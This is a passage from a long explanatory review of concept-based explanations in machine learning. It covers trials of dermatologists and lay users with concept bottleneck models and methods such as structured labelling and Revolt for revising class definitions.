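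Together, the grandmasters improved from 13 correct answers to 24 out of 52. One concept combined improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's, sometimes through moves that break the usual principles of chess. The grandmaster who studied it solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards, and described one of AlphaZero's plans as "not natural". The grandmaster who studied another concept, about valuing space over material, did not learn it. That grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson but rejected AlphaZero's move in a different puzzle afterwards.

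The improvement is encouraging, but the study had no group that practised on unrelated positions, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters may also have learned AlphaZero's general style rather than the particular concepts. The study did include a comparison with random positions for the student network, which learned much less from them.

The concepts never received names, because the grandmasters learned them from examples. A clinic would need names, at least for patient records. De Santis and colleagues automate the naming. They train a sparse autoencoder on an existing classifier's activations and show GPT-4.1 ten images that strongly activate each feature and ten that don't. GPT-4.1 proposes a name, then marks the concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 images. The researchers then train a new bottleneck on these labels instead of using the autoencoder's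 features directly, because a proposed name is only a guess about what a feature detects.

They limited each model to an average of five concepts for 95 per cent of the total contribution to a decision:

| | Original classifier | Model's own concepts | Best earlier method tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 76.7% | 73.7% | 69.1% |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 72.8% | 64.6% |
| Everyday images (ImageNet) | 76.2% | 72.2% | 62.2% |

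Naming and labelling cost about 16 cents per concept, or roughly $12 for the 73 lesion concepts. Some earlier vocabularies from language models included "warm to the touch", which a photograph can't show. Starting from the classifier's own features largely avoids this problem, but some names were still doubtful. These included references to skin tone, which may have come from how the program highlighted parts of the images. Leakage also remained. On the birds, the advantage over random words disappeared once the model used ten or more concepts per decision.

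The chess researchers could trust AlphaZero's unfamiliar ideas because it wins. A skin classifier that is right 79 per cent of the time doesn't justify the same trust, and its unfamiliar concepts may be artefacts of the camera. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) uses a language model to screen out concepts that describe backgrounds or other shortcuts, but a language model can't confirm that a sign is real if dermatologists don't know it. GPT-4.1 also labelled De Santis and colleagues' test images, so their concept AUC of 0.81 on the lesions measures agreement with GPT-4.1. To find out whether a new sign is real, dermatologists would have to learn it from examples, label it on other lesions without knowing the diagnoses, and compare their labels with the biopsy results.

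## Whether people decide better with concept explanations

A dermatologist may understand a model's reasons and still make the same diagnoses she would have made without them. Researchers test whether concept explanations help by asking people to decide cases with and without them and counting the correct answers. The key comparison is between showing people the model's answer with its concepts and showing them the answer alone. If a study compares the explained answer only with no support from the model, researchers can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the answer.

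When there are two possible answers, a person can be right by accepting correct advice or by rejecting wrong advice:

accuracy with support = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *r*

How often a person decides correctly with a model's advice depends on how often the model is right, how often the person accepts correct advice, and how often the person rejects wrong advice. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 lesions correctly. If a dermatologist accepts 72 of the 80 correct answers and rejects 10 of the 20 wrong ones, she is right 82 times. If an explanation then makes her more trusting, she might accept 76 of the correct answers but reject only six of the wrong ones, and she would still be right 82 times. An explanation has to help her tell good advice from bad, because a general increase in trust can add as many errors as it removes.

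### A list of signs for dermatologists

The most detailed evidence from specialists comes from a group at the German Cancer Research Center in Heidelberg. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) tested a system that distinguishes melanomas from moles (nevi) and names the signs behind each diagnosis.

They first needed a vocabulary. Dermatologists have no single agreed one, since some use metaphors such as "streaks" and others prefer geometric terms such as "radial lines". The researchers combined established signs from several published sources and took comments from dermatologists in a pilot study and from those who labelled the images. A panel of board-certified dermatologists approved the German list, and two approved its English translation. It has ten signs of melanoma and eight of nevi, and several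 of them form pairs that differ in one detail:

| Sign of melanoma | Sign of a nevus |
|---|---|
| Radial lines around part of the edge | Radial lines around the whole edge |
| Blood vessels of several shapes | Blood vessels of one shape |
| Parallel lines on the skin's ridges (palms and soles) | Parallel lines in the skin's furrows (palms and soles) |
| Pigment that extends beyond a surgical scar | Pigment that stays within the scar |

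Fourteen dermatologists then labelled 3,611 images of 1,981 lesions, choosing signs from the list and marking where each one appeared. They knew the biopsy result and had to justify it, so their labels may partly reflect the diagnosis. One dermatologist labelled every image, and the other 13 labelled between 200 and 300 lesions each. The researchers gave each image every sign that any dermatologist had chosen for it.

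One annotator chose "melanoma simulator" for most of the nevi, so it became the system's most common explanation for a nevus. The term describes a harmless lesion that looks like a melanoma, so only someone who already knows the diagnosis can apply it with confidence. Many of the clinicians who later tested the system disagreed with this explanation.

The system is a concept bottleneck that diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two of the ten melanoma signs. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas and the share of nevi it classifies correctly, was 81 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for an ordinary network.

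Chanda and colleagues also measured how much the system's choice of signs overlapped with clinicians' choices. They used the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared signs divided by the total number of signs on both lists. If a clinician picks three signs and the system picks two, with one in common, the overlap is 2 × 1 / (3 + 2) = 0.4. The average overlap was 0.27 between the system and a clinician, and 0.28 between two clinicians looking at the same image.

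Both figures are low, although the researchers call this strong alignment. They include cases where the system and the clinician made different diagnoses, so the signs would seldom match. When both diagnosed melanoma, the overlap rose to 0.46, but when both diagnosed a nevus it was only 0.23. Even with an approved list, specialists often gave different reasons from one another, so no system could match all of them closely.

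### 116 clinicians in three phases

The trial took place in 2022 with 116 participants, nearly all of them board-certified or trainee dermatologists. In the first phase, they diagnosed 15 images without help, choosing signs from the list and marking them on the image. At least two weeks later, they diagnosed the same lesions with the system's diagnosis beside each one. After at least two more weeks, they diagnosed them again, this time with the system's diagnosis, a written list of the signs it had found, and outlines showing where it had found them. The researchers didn't tell participants that the lesions were the same.

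They could choose "melanoma", "nevus (excise)" or "nevus (leave in)", because doctors often remove a mole as a precaution. The removal figures in this table come from the 2023 preprint by Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, which has the same title as the published paper.

| | No support | System's diagnosis | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Melanomas recognised | 59.6% | 63.9% | 67.9% |
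| Nevi recognised | 72.8% | 80.8% | 78.6% |
| Melanomas they would remove | 74.5% | 90.3% | 90.5% |
| Nevi they would leave in | 57.6% | 48.8% | 46.0% |
| Confidence in own diagnosis (1–10) | 6.66 | 7.52 | 7.78 |
| Trust in the system's diagnosis (1–10) | – | 6.72 | 6.96 |

The system's diagnosis clearly helped, but adding the explanation made no significant difference to accuracy (*p* = 0.34). Between the second phase and the third, which added the explanation, 52 clinicians improved, 34 got worse and 30 stayed the same. With explanations, they recognised more melanomas but misjudged more harmless moles (nevi). The decision to remove a lesion matters more to patients than how it is classified, and the explanations brought almost no benefit to that decision. Clinicians would have removed about the same share of melanomas and slightly more harmless moles.

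Explanations also made clinicians agree with the system slightly more often, on 79.5 per cent of images instead of 77.1 per cent, a statistically significant increase. When the system was wrong, agreement rose from 63 to 67.9 per cent, but that change could be due to chance (*p* = 0.126). Together with the system's accuracy, these figures suggest that agreement with correct diagnoses rose by only about two points, from 80 to 82 per cent. This resembles the example at the start of this section, where accepting more of both good and bad advice left accuracy unchanged. However, clinicians can agree with the system without following its advice, since both can make the same mistake independently.

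Clinicians scored 73 per cent with explanations, but would have scored about 81 per cent by simply copying the system's diagnosis. The explanations did little to help clinicians recognise when to accept the system's diagnosis over their own.

Trust and confidence did increase significantly. Chanda and colleagues report gains of 17.5 per cent for trust and 12.3 per cent for confidence, but the averages in the table rose by less than 4 per cent. The larger figures are probably averages of the percentage change for each image, which count a rise from 2 to 4 as a gain of 100 per cent but a fall from 4 to 2 as a loss of only 50 per cent.

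### The eye-tracking follow-up

The same group later reported a more favourable result in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025). Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 images, half of them melanomas, while a webcam or a dedicated device tracked their eyes. The dermatologists' balanced accuracy was 79.9 per cent when they saw only the system's diagnosis and 82.7 per cent when they also saw explanations (*p* = 0.013). Each image is worth 6.25 points, so the average gain of 2.8 points is slightly less than half an additional correct diagnosis per dermatologist.

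Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons why this trial succeeded where the first had not. The dermatologists only had to diagnose each lesion, without also rating their trust and confidence. The system was also more accurate, at 86.5 per cent. Its explanations gave only the sign detected with the highest confidence, whereas the first version had listed every sign it detected, including doubtful ones.

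The two results may also differ less than they seem to. The reported effect size implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 5 points for the gain in the follow-up, which includes the first trial's gain of about one point.

Both trials also presented the explanations last, so any improvement from seeing the lesions again or getting used to the task would be credited to the explanations. Chanda and colleagues reply that doctors remember medical images poorly, citing studies of radiologists, and they left at least two weeks between phases. But a dermatologist can get better at using the system without remembering the lesions. Having half of the participants start with explanations would have balanced out such effects.

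The order of the phases in the first trial may also have made the explanations look less useful. Clinicians had searched every lesion for the listed signs in the first phase, so they may have kept doing so in the second, when the system showed only its diagnosis.

The eye-tracking data show that explanations took dermatologists extra effort. When they agreed with the system, their eyes stopped at an average of 14.2 points per image without explanations and 16.7 with them. When they disagreed, the averages were 19.6 and 22.7. The dermatologists were evidently looking at the explanations, especially when they disagreed with the system, but eye movements can't show whether they found the explanations convincing.

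It's unclear who benefits most. In the first trial, clinicians who took part in scientific discussions of dermoscopy (examining skin through a special magnifier) gained the most from explanations, while those who rarely used it became less accurate. The follow-up found no link between experience and benefit, but it measured experience as years in the profession, not familiarity with dermoscopy. A concept explanation probably helps most if the reader already uses its vocabulary.

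### Smaller trials with professionals

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, let clinicians correct the model's concepts, which neither of the Heidelberg trials allowed. The 12 clinicians, who had expertise in dermatology, were given a slider for each of 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale". Each clinician judged ten photographs, each showing either melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model was 88 per cent accurate in general but only 70 per cent accurate on these ten.

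Seven of the 12 clinicians used the sliders, and their diagnoses were right 78.6 per cent of the time, against 78.0 per cent for the other five. Six of the 12 also had saliency maps. They were right 81.7 per cent of the time, against 75.0 per cent for those without the maps, but with groups this small the difference may be chance (*p* = 0.09). Every participant had both concepts and sliders, so the study can't show whether clinicians decide better with either than with the model's answer alone.

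Simulated corrections usually made Koh and colleagues' models more accurate. In Furby and colleagues' study, by contrast, corrections by clinicians generally made the concepts more accurate but mostly failed to improve the model's diagnoses. Only 14 of the 93 changes altered the diagnosis. The clinicians were adjusting concepts that mattered to them, but the model seems to have given those concepts little weight. They also made some changes to see how the model would react.

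Other trials with professionals are small or rely on participants' opinions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, found six studies of concept-based explanations. In the largest, 46 participants in six hospitals found explanations based on anatomical landmarks and image quality useful in 75 per cent of cases. That is encouraging, but people can find an explanation useful without making better decisions.

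The review also compares three studies of prostate scans. In two of them, each with ten participants, explanations that highlighted parts of the image were unpopular with radiologists or failed to help them detect lesions. In the third, seven participants used interactive concept explanations, and the results were positive for understanding, trust and the accuracy of a standard risk score. The review takes this as evidence that the type of explanation matters. It may well, but the studies had different designs, and seven people are too few to settle the question.

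### Phishing emails and sparrows

The best-controlled comparison used lay participants. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) recruited people online for two experiments. In the final samples, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and another 342 classified photographs as one of two species of sparrow.

The researchers assigned each person to one of four conditions: no support, the model's answer alone, the answer with six concepts, or the answer with six concepts that the person could switch on and off. Everyone judged ten items, chosen so that the model was right about eight and wrong about two. Participants never learned whether their own answers were correct.

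| Share of correct answers | No support | Answer only | Answer and concepts | Interactive concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Sparrows | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |
| Sparrows, when the model was right | 74% | 85% | 90% | 89% |

In both tasks, people given concept explanations did significantly better than people with no support. People given either form of concept explanation did not do significantly better overall than people given only the answer, so that comparison was inconclusive. In the sparrow task, people given only the answer also did not do significantly better than people with no support, which makes the concepts look more valuable than they were.

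When the model was wrong, fixed concepts seemed to help people with the emails but not with the sparrows. With the emails, people who saw fixed concepts gave the right answer 68 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for people who saw only the model's answer (*p* = 0.047). With the sparrows, the overall scores imply about 50 per cent for fixed concepts and 55 per cent for the answer alone. The interactive group scored 60 per cent. Most people know what a normal email looks like, so they may have noticed when the stated reasons didn't fit, whereas few would have known enough about sparrows to do the same.

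Participants using the interactive concepts were more likely to change a concept if the model had got it wrong. With the sparrows, they changed 33 per cent of the wrong concepts and 5 per cent of the right ones. With the emails, the figures were 22 and 9 per cent. The sparrow concept "striped chest" is easier to check than the email concept "operational tone". When two of the researchers labelled the material independently, they agreed on 90 per cent of the sparrow labels and 74 per cent of the email labels.

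The researchers excluded 38 per cent of participants in the sparrow experiment, mostly for failing attention checks, and most of those who failed were in the group with no support. To fill that group, the researchers stopped assigning people at random after the first 400. The results were the same when they analysed only those 400. If the people left in the group with no support were unusually careful, the study would underestimate the benefit of support.

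### The people who used the interactive concepts

About a third of the people given interactive concepts never changed one. When Bogani and colleagues excluded these people, accuracy in the interactive sparrow group rose from 83 to 86 per cent. This was significantly better than the 79 per cent in the group shown only the answer (*p* = 0.049), and the researchers conclude that actively using the concepts is crucial.

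However, people chose whether to use the concepts, and those who did may already have been more careful. Leaving out those who didn't breaks the random assignment, because careless people remain in the answer-only group. The published figures suggest that this matters. If all 86 people averaged 83 per cent and the 56 who used the concepts averaged 86 per cent, the other 30 averaged about 77 per cent. Those 30 had the same information as the group with fixed concepts, which averaged 82 per cent. They were probably less attentive than average, which would mean that the people who used the concepts were more attentive.

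A standard way to deal with this is to compare the full groups and divide by the share who used the feature. It assumes that being able to click on a concept makes no difference to someone who never does:

effect of using the concepts = (83% − 82%) / 0.65 ≈ 1.5 points

Switching concepts on and off may have added between one and two points to the benefit of seeing them, but the difference behind this estimate was not significant. People were right on 88 per cent of the photographs where they changed a concept and 79 per cent of those where they didn't, but this gap may exist because they changed concepts mainly on photographs where they could see the bird's features clearly.

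Bogani and colleagues acknowledge the problem but doubt that it explains everything, because leaving out inactive participants did not produce a comparable improvement with the emails. Their supplementary results weaken this argument. The odds of a correct answer were 1.15 times as high with interactive email concepts as with the answer alone when everyone was included, and 1.41 times as high when inactive participants were left out. The latter difference was still not significant, but the increase was in the direction self-selection would predict.

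### Blackjack

Furby and colleagues also tested 104 lay people, mostly university staff and students, on blackjack. A model recommended each move, and its concepts included the total of the player's cards and the dealer's first card. A move counted as right if a published strategy guide recommended it. Some players had a model that chose the right move 99 per cent of the time in tests, and others had one that did so 81 per cent of the time.

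With the better model, players chose the right move 84.6 per cent of the time when they saw only its recommendation and 91.0 per cent when they also saw its concepts. With the weaker model, the figures were 78.1 and 81.4 per cent. These results are the clearest sign in any of these studies that people can decide better when they see a model's concepts as well as its answer. But each group had only 13 people, and the reported *p* value of 0.042 comes from a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement. A two-sided test would give about 0.08.

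Sliders for changing the concepts brought no further significant gain, and only 23 of the 52 people who had them used them. Players agreed with the model on 86.7 per cent of the moves where they changed a concept, against 77.1 per cent of other moves. Furby and colleagues interpret the higher agreement as trust that was sometimes misplaced. However, the higher figure includes matches with any recommendation the model made before or after the changes, which gave players more chances to agree. A player could also have moved the sliders until the model recommended the move she already wanted.

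### Why the results differ

Bogani and colleagues propose that concepts help when people find the task difficult, when the concepts are easy to identify and when people engage with them. The sparrow task met the first two conditions better than the email task. People gave the highest confidence rating for 25 per cent of their email answers but only 12 per cent of their sparrow answers. Their accuracy without support was nearly the same in both tasks, so the tasks differed in how difficult they felt.

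These conditions are plausible, but two experiments can't separate their effects, because the sparrow task was less familiar than the email task and its concepts were also more objective. The researchers also chose photographs in which every concept was clearly visible, and removed the senders' addresses from the emails. In practice, an email user would probably look at the address first, and a photograph of a lesion may be blurred.

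Melanoma only partly fits this scheme. It is hard to diagnose, which should make explanations more helpful, but clinicians' low agreement on its signs suggests that the concepts are hard to identify. Dermatologists also have years of practice in judging lesions, so they have less to learn from a list of familiar signs than a beginner trying to identify a Savannah sparrow, although they are better able to notice when a listed sign is absent.

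The amount of information may also matter. The Heidelberg group's more successful trial showed one sign per lesion, and Bogani and colleagues used six concepts. Both are consistent with Ramaswamy's findings on long lists.

### Trust and warranted trust

Many studies measure trust by asking participants to report it. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, asked participants after each image how much they trusted the system. High ratings are desirable only if the trust is warranted, meaning that people rely on the system more when it is right than when it is wrong, and do so for reasons that affect its answers.

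The first Heidelberg trial gives little support for this. The explanations described the evidence for a sign as strong or weak, but clinicians' average trust was 6.95 when the system had strong evidence for at least one sign and 6.96 when it had strong evidence for none. Their trust depended much more on whether they agreed with the diagnosis, averaging 7.55 when they did and 4.8 when they didn't. It also rose slightly when the system's signs for a melanoma matched the ones they had chosen. Explanations that match people's own reasons may only make them more comfortable with an opinion they already hold.

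Furby and colleagues suggest that changing concepts helped their clinicians to trust the model appropriately. When clinicians changed concepts, they agreed with the model's first diagnosis in 21 of 32 cases (66 per cent), close to the model's accuracy of 70 per cent. When they didn't, they agreed in 72 of 88 cases (82 per cent). But clinicians were probably more likely to change concepts when they already doubted the diagnosis. An agreement rate close to the model's accuracy is also weak evidence of appropriate trust, because clinicians could be agreeing when the model is wrong and disagreeing when it is right.

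Errors in the concepts can make people distrust a model's correct answer. Bogani and colleagues did an exploratory analysis of the photographs that the model in the sparrow experiment had classified correctly. Among people who could not change the concepts, each wrongly detected concept was associated with a drop of about 28 per cent in their odds of answering correctly, though this could be due to chance. There was no such drop among people who could change the concepts, and the difference between the two groups was just significant (*p* = 0.042). People may be less likely to distrust the whole system over an obvious mistake if they can fix it.

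Trust can also be misplaced when an explanation doesn't describe how the model works. In the eye-tracking trial, the system had one output for the diagnosis and another for the signs, so it was no longer a strict bottleneck. A dermatologist who confirmed that the radial lines were there had not checked whether the model used them to reach its diagnosis. The trial is evidence that naming a relevant sign can help people diagnose, whether or not the model used it.

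*Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection* shows how an explanation can miss a dangerous bias in a model. TCAV found that medical instruments in the image had no significant influence on the class "normal", while concept relevance propagation, which produces a heat map for each concept, suggested that they did. The researchers then pasted instruments into images that had none. The model's accuracy on diseased cases fell from 94.3 to 78.3 per cent, so the instruments were biasing its predictions towards "normal". A doctor who relied on the TCAV result would have had no reason to be more cautious when an instrument was in view, although the model was then almost four times as likely to miss disease.

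## Sorting examples into concept groups

Experts' concepts can also make training data easier to relabel. In structured labelling, people sort examples into named groups, such as "botanical gardens" or "garden tools", and assign each group to a target class. They can leave a doubtful group unassigned until they have seen more examples. If they change their minds about what belongs to a class, they reassign the group, which relabels every example in it.

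### Why labels change

In ordinary labelling, the labeller must give a final answer on every example, including the first. This works if they already know exactly what belongs to the class, but Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) showed in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* that labellers often don't. They call the gradual change in a labeller's idea of a class "concept evolution", where "concept" means the target class.

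*Better Machine Learning Through Data* (Amershi, 2016) describes a study in which nine machine-learning experts labelled the same 200 web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, they gave the same label both times to 81.7 per cent of the pages, so about 37 of the 200 labels changed. A model that perfectly reproduced such an expert's first labels would seem to be wrong on about 18 per cent of the pages if tested against that expert's second labels.

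Some of these changes were probably slips. Slips should move about as many pages into the class as out of it, whereas a new idea of the class often moves more pages one way than the other. The researchers therefore used a test of symmetry. If *a* pages move into the class and *b* move out, the test for two classes calculates

χ² = (*a* − *b*)² / (*a* + *b*)

If 37 changes split 19 to 18, the result is 1/37, or about 0.03, which is consistent with slips. If they split 28 to 9, the result is 361/37, or about 9.8, and a value that large would occur by chance about twice in a thousand tries. By this kind of test, six of the nine experts changed their labels significantly. The other three may have changed their minds too, because the test can't detect changes that cancel out. Someone who moves ten pages about botanical gardens out of "gardening" and ten about garden furniture into it has revised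 the class considerably, but the test would give a result of zero.

Labellers can be inconsistent without changing their idea of the class. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) had two annotators label examples of antithesis, a rhetorical contrast, in research papers, with "annoying" as one possible label. Each annotator saw 80 examples a second time without being told, and gave the same label to 61 and 67 of them (76 and 84 per cent), about as consistent as Kulesza and colleagues' experts. One annotator moved three examples into "annoying" and four out of it, while the other moved two in and none out. Neither result suggests a shift in standards, though so few changes could reveal only a large one. The second annotator also used "annoying" more often in a later batch, labelled on a different day, so her standard may have shifted.

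Structured labelling is designed for labellers whose idea of the class changes. It does less to prevent careless mistakes, since a tired labeller can still put a page in the wrong group.

Changing a definition creates a lot of rework when other people have already applied the old one. Simard and colleagues describe a typical company process in which the person who needs a model writes labelling guidelines and sends out perhaps 50,000 examples for labelling. After looking at the results, that person may find that the guidelines were wrong and have to start again. One round of labelling, training and testing usually takes weeks.

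### Filing first and deciding later

Amershi illustrates structured labelling with the question "Is this a cat?" An ordinary labelling tool has one box for "cat" and another for "not cat". In the structured version, the labeller can create named groups inside each box, such as "definitely cat", "cat poster" and "lions". They can move a group to the other box, merge it with another group or split it.

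Group names help labellers remember their earlier decisions. Someone who put a lion under "not cat" may have forgotten it a hundred pictures later. With a group called "lions" on the screen, the labeller can put the next lion in the same place. If lions should count as cats after all, moving the group corrects all of their labels.

An assisted version suggests a group for each new item. The patent on the method, *Structured labeling to facilitate concept evolution in machine learning*, lists several ways to calculate the suggestion. One is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of word weights point in the same direction:

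similarity = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

Suppose a new page has weights of 3 for "print" and 1 for "diary". A page in the "cat poster" group has weights of 2 and 0, and a page in the "blogs" group has 1 and 3. The new page's similarity to the poster page is 6 / (√10 × 2), or 0.95, and its similarity to the blog page is 6 / (√10 × √10), or 0.6, so the program would suggest the "cat poster" group. It can also propose a description for a group from search terms associated with its items.

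Kulesza and colleagues ran five experiments, including a controlled laboratory study, and found that people labelled more consistently with structured labelling than with ordinary labelling. Amershi adds that participants revised their labels significantly more with the structured tool and preferred it. The reported differences in consistency, number of groups and number of revisions all had *p* values of 0.038 or less.

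People probably made more revisions to bring earlier labels into line with later ones, rather than because they were less decisive, since their consistency also improved. Consistency is a reasonable measure when the labeller defines the class. It is less adequate for melanoma, because a dermatologist can label the same harmless lesion "melanoma" every time. In the assisted version, the suggestions may also have raised consistency by keeping similarly worded pages together, whether or not the wording was relevant to the class.

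### The map from groups to classes

Write *g*(*x*) for the group that contains example *x*, and *m* for a table that gives the class of each group. The label is then

label of *x* = *m*(*g*(*x*))

This has the same form as the concept bottleneck's *y* = *f*(*g*(*x*)), with a table that a person can edit in place of the trained predictor *f*. To revise the class, the person changes entries in *m* and leaves *g* alone. For 1,000 web pages, the table might look like this:

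| Group | Pages | First class | Revised class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing vegetables | 420 | Gardening | Gardening |
| Garden tools | 150 | Gardening | Gardening |
| Botanical gardens | 80 | Gardening | Not gardening |
| Commercial farming | 350 | Not gardening | Not gardening |

The revision changes one entry and relabels 80 pages. With ordinary labelling, the same person would have to find those 80 pages among the 650 labelled "gardening".

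The revised labels are only as good as the groups. Suppose ten of the botanical garden pages give advice on growing plants at home, and the labeller still considers those pages gardening. Moving the whole group then gives those ten pages the wrong label, and leaving it where it was gives the other 70 the wrong label. For *n* examples,

lowest possible error = 1 − (1/*n*) ∑<sub>groups</sub> (number of examples in the group's most common class)

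Here it is 10 / 1,000, or 1 per cent. No choice of *m* can do better. All the errors fall within the group that the labeller wanted to correct, where 12.5 per cent of the pages are now wrong. The formula is the one for the accuracy ceiling of a concept vocabulary, applied to groups.

Under the first definition, the botanical garden group was pure, meaning that all its pages belonged to the same class. It became mixed when the definition changed, so a team can't assume that a pure group will stay pure after later revisions.

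The labeller can repair this group by splitting it into "visiting botanical gardens" and "advice from botanical gardens". Splitting never raises the lowest possible error, because both parts can keep the class of the original group, but every split adds a decision. If each page has its own group, the lowest possible error is zero, but the labeller has to make 1,000 decisions, as in ordinary labelling. Fine groups make sense near a boundary that may move, and broad ones elsewhere. "Commercial farming" can probably stay as one group, while pages about allotments may need several.

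Before moving a group, the labeller can check a random sample of it. If ten of the 80 pages don't belong with the rest, a sample of ten has a 24 per cent chance of missing all ten. A sample of 20 reduces this to about 5 per cent. Checking 20 pages is still much less work than checking 80, but for a group of 25 it is simpler to check them all.

*Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) proposes dividing the relabelling between a program and people when a revision doesn't follow existing groups exactly. The program first identifies the examples that the new definition might affect. It relabels those with enough recorded data to apply the definition. When the answer depends on expert judgement or missing information, it sends examples to people, prioritising examples whose labels are hard to infer and that are typical of many others. For botanical gardens,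 the program could relabel pages that contain only opening hours and ticket prices, and the labeller could read the pages that mention soil.

### Arranging the groups in a schema

Simard and colleagues extend the idea to a schema, in which groups belong to broader groups. Suppose "Sport" contains "Football", "Tennis" and "Golf". Labelling a page "Golf" also labels it "Sport" by implication. If the team later decides that golf is a leisure activity, it can move "Golf" out of "Sport". This one change removes the implied "Sport" label from every golf page, however many there are, without anyone editing the pages individually.

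The team can also undo the decision by moving "Golf" back, which restores the earlier labels exactly. With plain yes-or-no labels, a team that had changed every golf page to "not sport" could not easily reverse the decision, because the golf pages would be mixed in with pages about cooking and politics.

A schema also documents the team's decisions. Simard and colleagues quote a woman at a Microsoft conference whose worst nightmare was needing to adjust a good model and finding that nobody could reproduce it. They describe teams whose key people have left and whose labels have no versions or documentation. A schema would show someone joining such a team within seconds whether the last team counted golf as a sport, which they can't tell from 50,000 yes-or-no labels.

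Simard and colleagues say that the extra labels in the gardening example help the person but not the learning algorithm, and ordinary training does use only the final class. But Amershi, a co-author of that paper, had suggested a year earlier that the groups contain further information, such as features related to a group or the model's accuracy on it. A classifier that is 95 per cent accurate on gardening pages overall may still fail on most pages about garden tools, and a developer with named groups can find this out without labelling anything new.

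A schema that allows each page in only one group causes trouble when groups overlap. A page about maintaining golf course grass could belong under "Golf" or "Lawn care". If the labeller files it under "Golf", a later decision about "Lawn care" won't apply to it.

Concept labels avoid this problem because one page can have both. A concept group is the set of examples with the same combination of concepts, and *m* has one entry for each combination. The expert only needs to decide on the combinations that occur in the data. With a long vocabulary, however, many groups may contain only one or two examples, so grouping saves less work. The team can merge small groups if the distinction between them doesn't affect any class the team is likely to need.

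### Groups built from disagreements

Sorting every example into groups takes time, and most examples may be easy. *Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017), a three-stage system for crowd workers, saves effort by grouping only the items that people disagree about.

Several workers first vote on whether an item belongs to the class. If they agree, the item gets that label; otherwise, they explain their votes. For the class "car", one worker might write that a picture shows only a wheel, while another counts any part of a car. Workers then use the explanations to sort the disputed items into named categories. Finally, the person who ordered the labels decides which class each category belongs to.

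Revolt replaces much of the work of writing labeling guidelines. Someone writing guidelines for "car" has to anticipate unclear cases, such as wheels, mirrors, toy cars and drawings, before seeing how often they occur. With Revolt, that person decides how to label the unclear cases after the workers have found them.

Chang and colleagues compared Revolt with ordinary crowd labelling and found that Revolt produced high-quality labels without written guidelines. Some of that quality may come from the person who requested the labels, who knows what the class should contain and makes the final decisions about the groups.

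The groups become more useful when the definition changes, because a team can relabel whole groups without collecting new data. Suppose the disputed pictures form four groups of ten, "mirror", "wheel", "interior" and "car". The requester first wants only pictures of whole cars and labels all four groups "not car". If the requester later decides to include parts of cars, they can relabel all 40 pictures with four decisions, one for each group.

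The names of the first three groups explain why workers disagreed. A picture of a wing mirror can be read as showing a car or a car part, and the reading the requester prefers will probably apply to all the mirror pictures. The group called "car" is more likely to be mixed. Its name repeats the target class and doesn't explain the disagreement, so one decision may have to cover pictures that belong in different classes. If only six of its ten pictures fit the new label, moving the group corrects six and mislabels four. Those four errors, all from one group, give an error rate of 10 per cent among the 40 relabelled pictures.

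A group named after the class is a sign that the sorting isn't finished. The requester could split the group by hand, or send it back to the workers and ask how its pictures differ.

Revolt also leaves the undisputed items ungrouped. Suppose every worker accepts toy cars as cars. The toys get the label "car" and no group of their own, and if the requester later wants only real vehicles, there is nothing to move. Even items that divide people can escape by chance. If each of three workers independently has an 80 per cent chance of accepting a certain kind of picture, they will all agree on

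0.8³ + 0.2³ = 0.52

of such pictures. About half would then be in a named group and half would not, so reassigning the group would leave the rest with the old label. A second search for pictures similar to those in the group would find some of the missing ones.

Revolt costs more than ordinary crowd labelling at first, but Chang and colleagues argue that reusing the groups makes up for this. If it costs three times as much as one round of ordinary labelling, it breaks even when a team would otherwise have paid for three rounds, so a team that is sure of its definition would waste money on it. Chang and colleagues also tested versions in which workers didn't collaborate, and found that collaboration gave more accurate labels at a lower cost.

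Revolt's groups come from crowd workers, who can judge everyday subjects such as cars. With skin lesions, they might disagree because none of them knew what to look for, or agree for the wrong reasons, and their explanations would be of little use to a dermatologist. Specialists could use the same three stages, and their disagreements would probably be more informative, but several of them would have to label every lesion. Little research has tested how well this would work. *Designing Ground Truth and the Social Life of Labels* (2021) notes that many studies have examined how crowd workers label data, but few have examined domain experts. The labelling teams it studied designed their labels in principled, iterative and improvisational ways, so at least some of them were also revising their classes as they went.

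### Defining groups by rules

A group can also consist of everything that matches a rule. *The Exploratory Labeling Assistant* (Felix, Dasgupta and Bertini, 2018) describes a tool for people who have tens of thousands of documents and only a rough idea of the categories they want. The person creates a label and lists terms that describe it. The program finds the documents that match, suggests more terms, and proposes new labels based on clusters of documents and related words. The person reads some matching and some non-matching documents, then edits the list of terms.

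Felix and colleagues used the tool to help investigators categorise emails from scams. An investigator might begin with the label "inheritance" and the terms "late uncle", "next of kin" and "bank". If "bank" brings in messages about stolen card details, deleting the term removes the messages that matched no other term. Lage and Doshi-Velez used a similar approach, in which experts defined a medical concept by listing the codes that belong to it.

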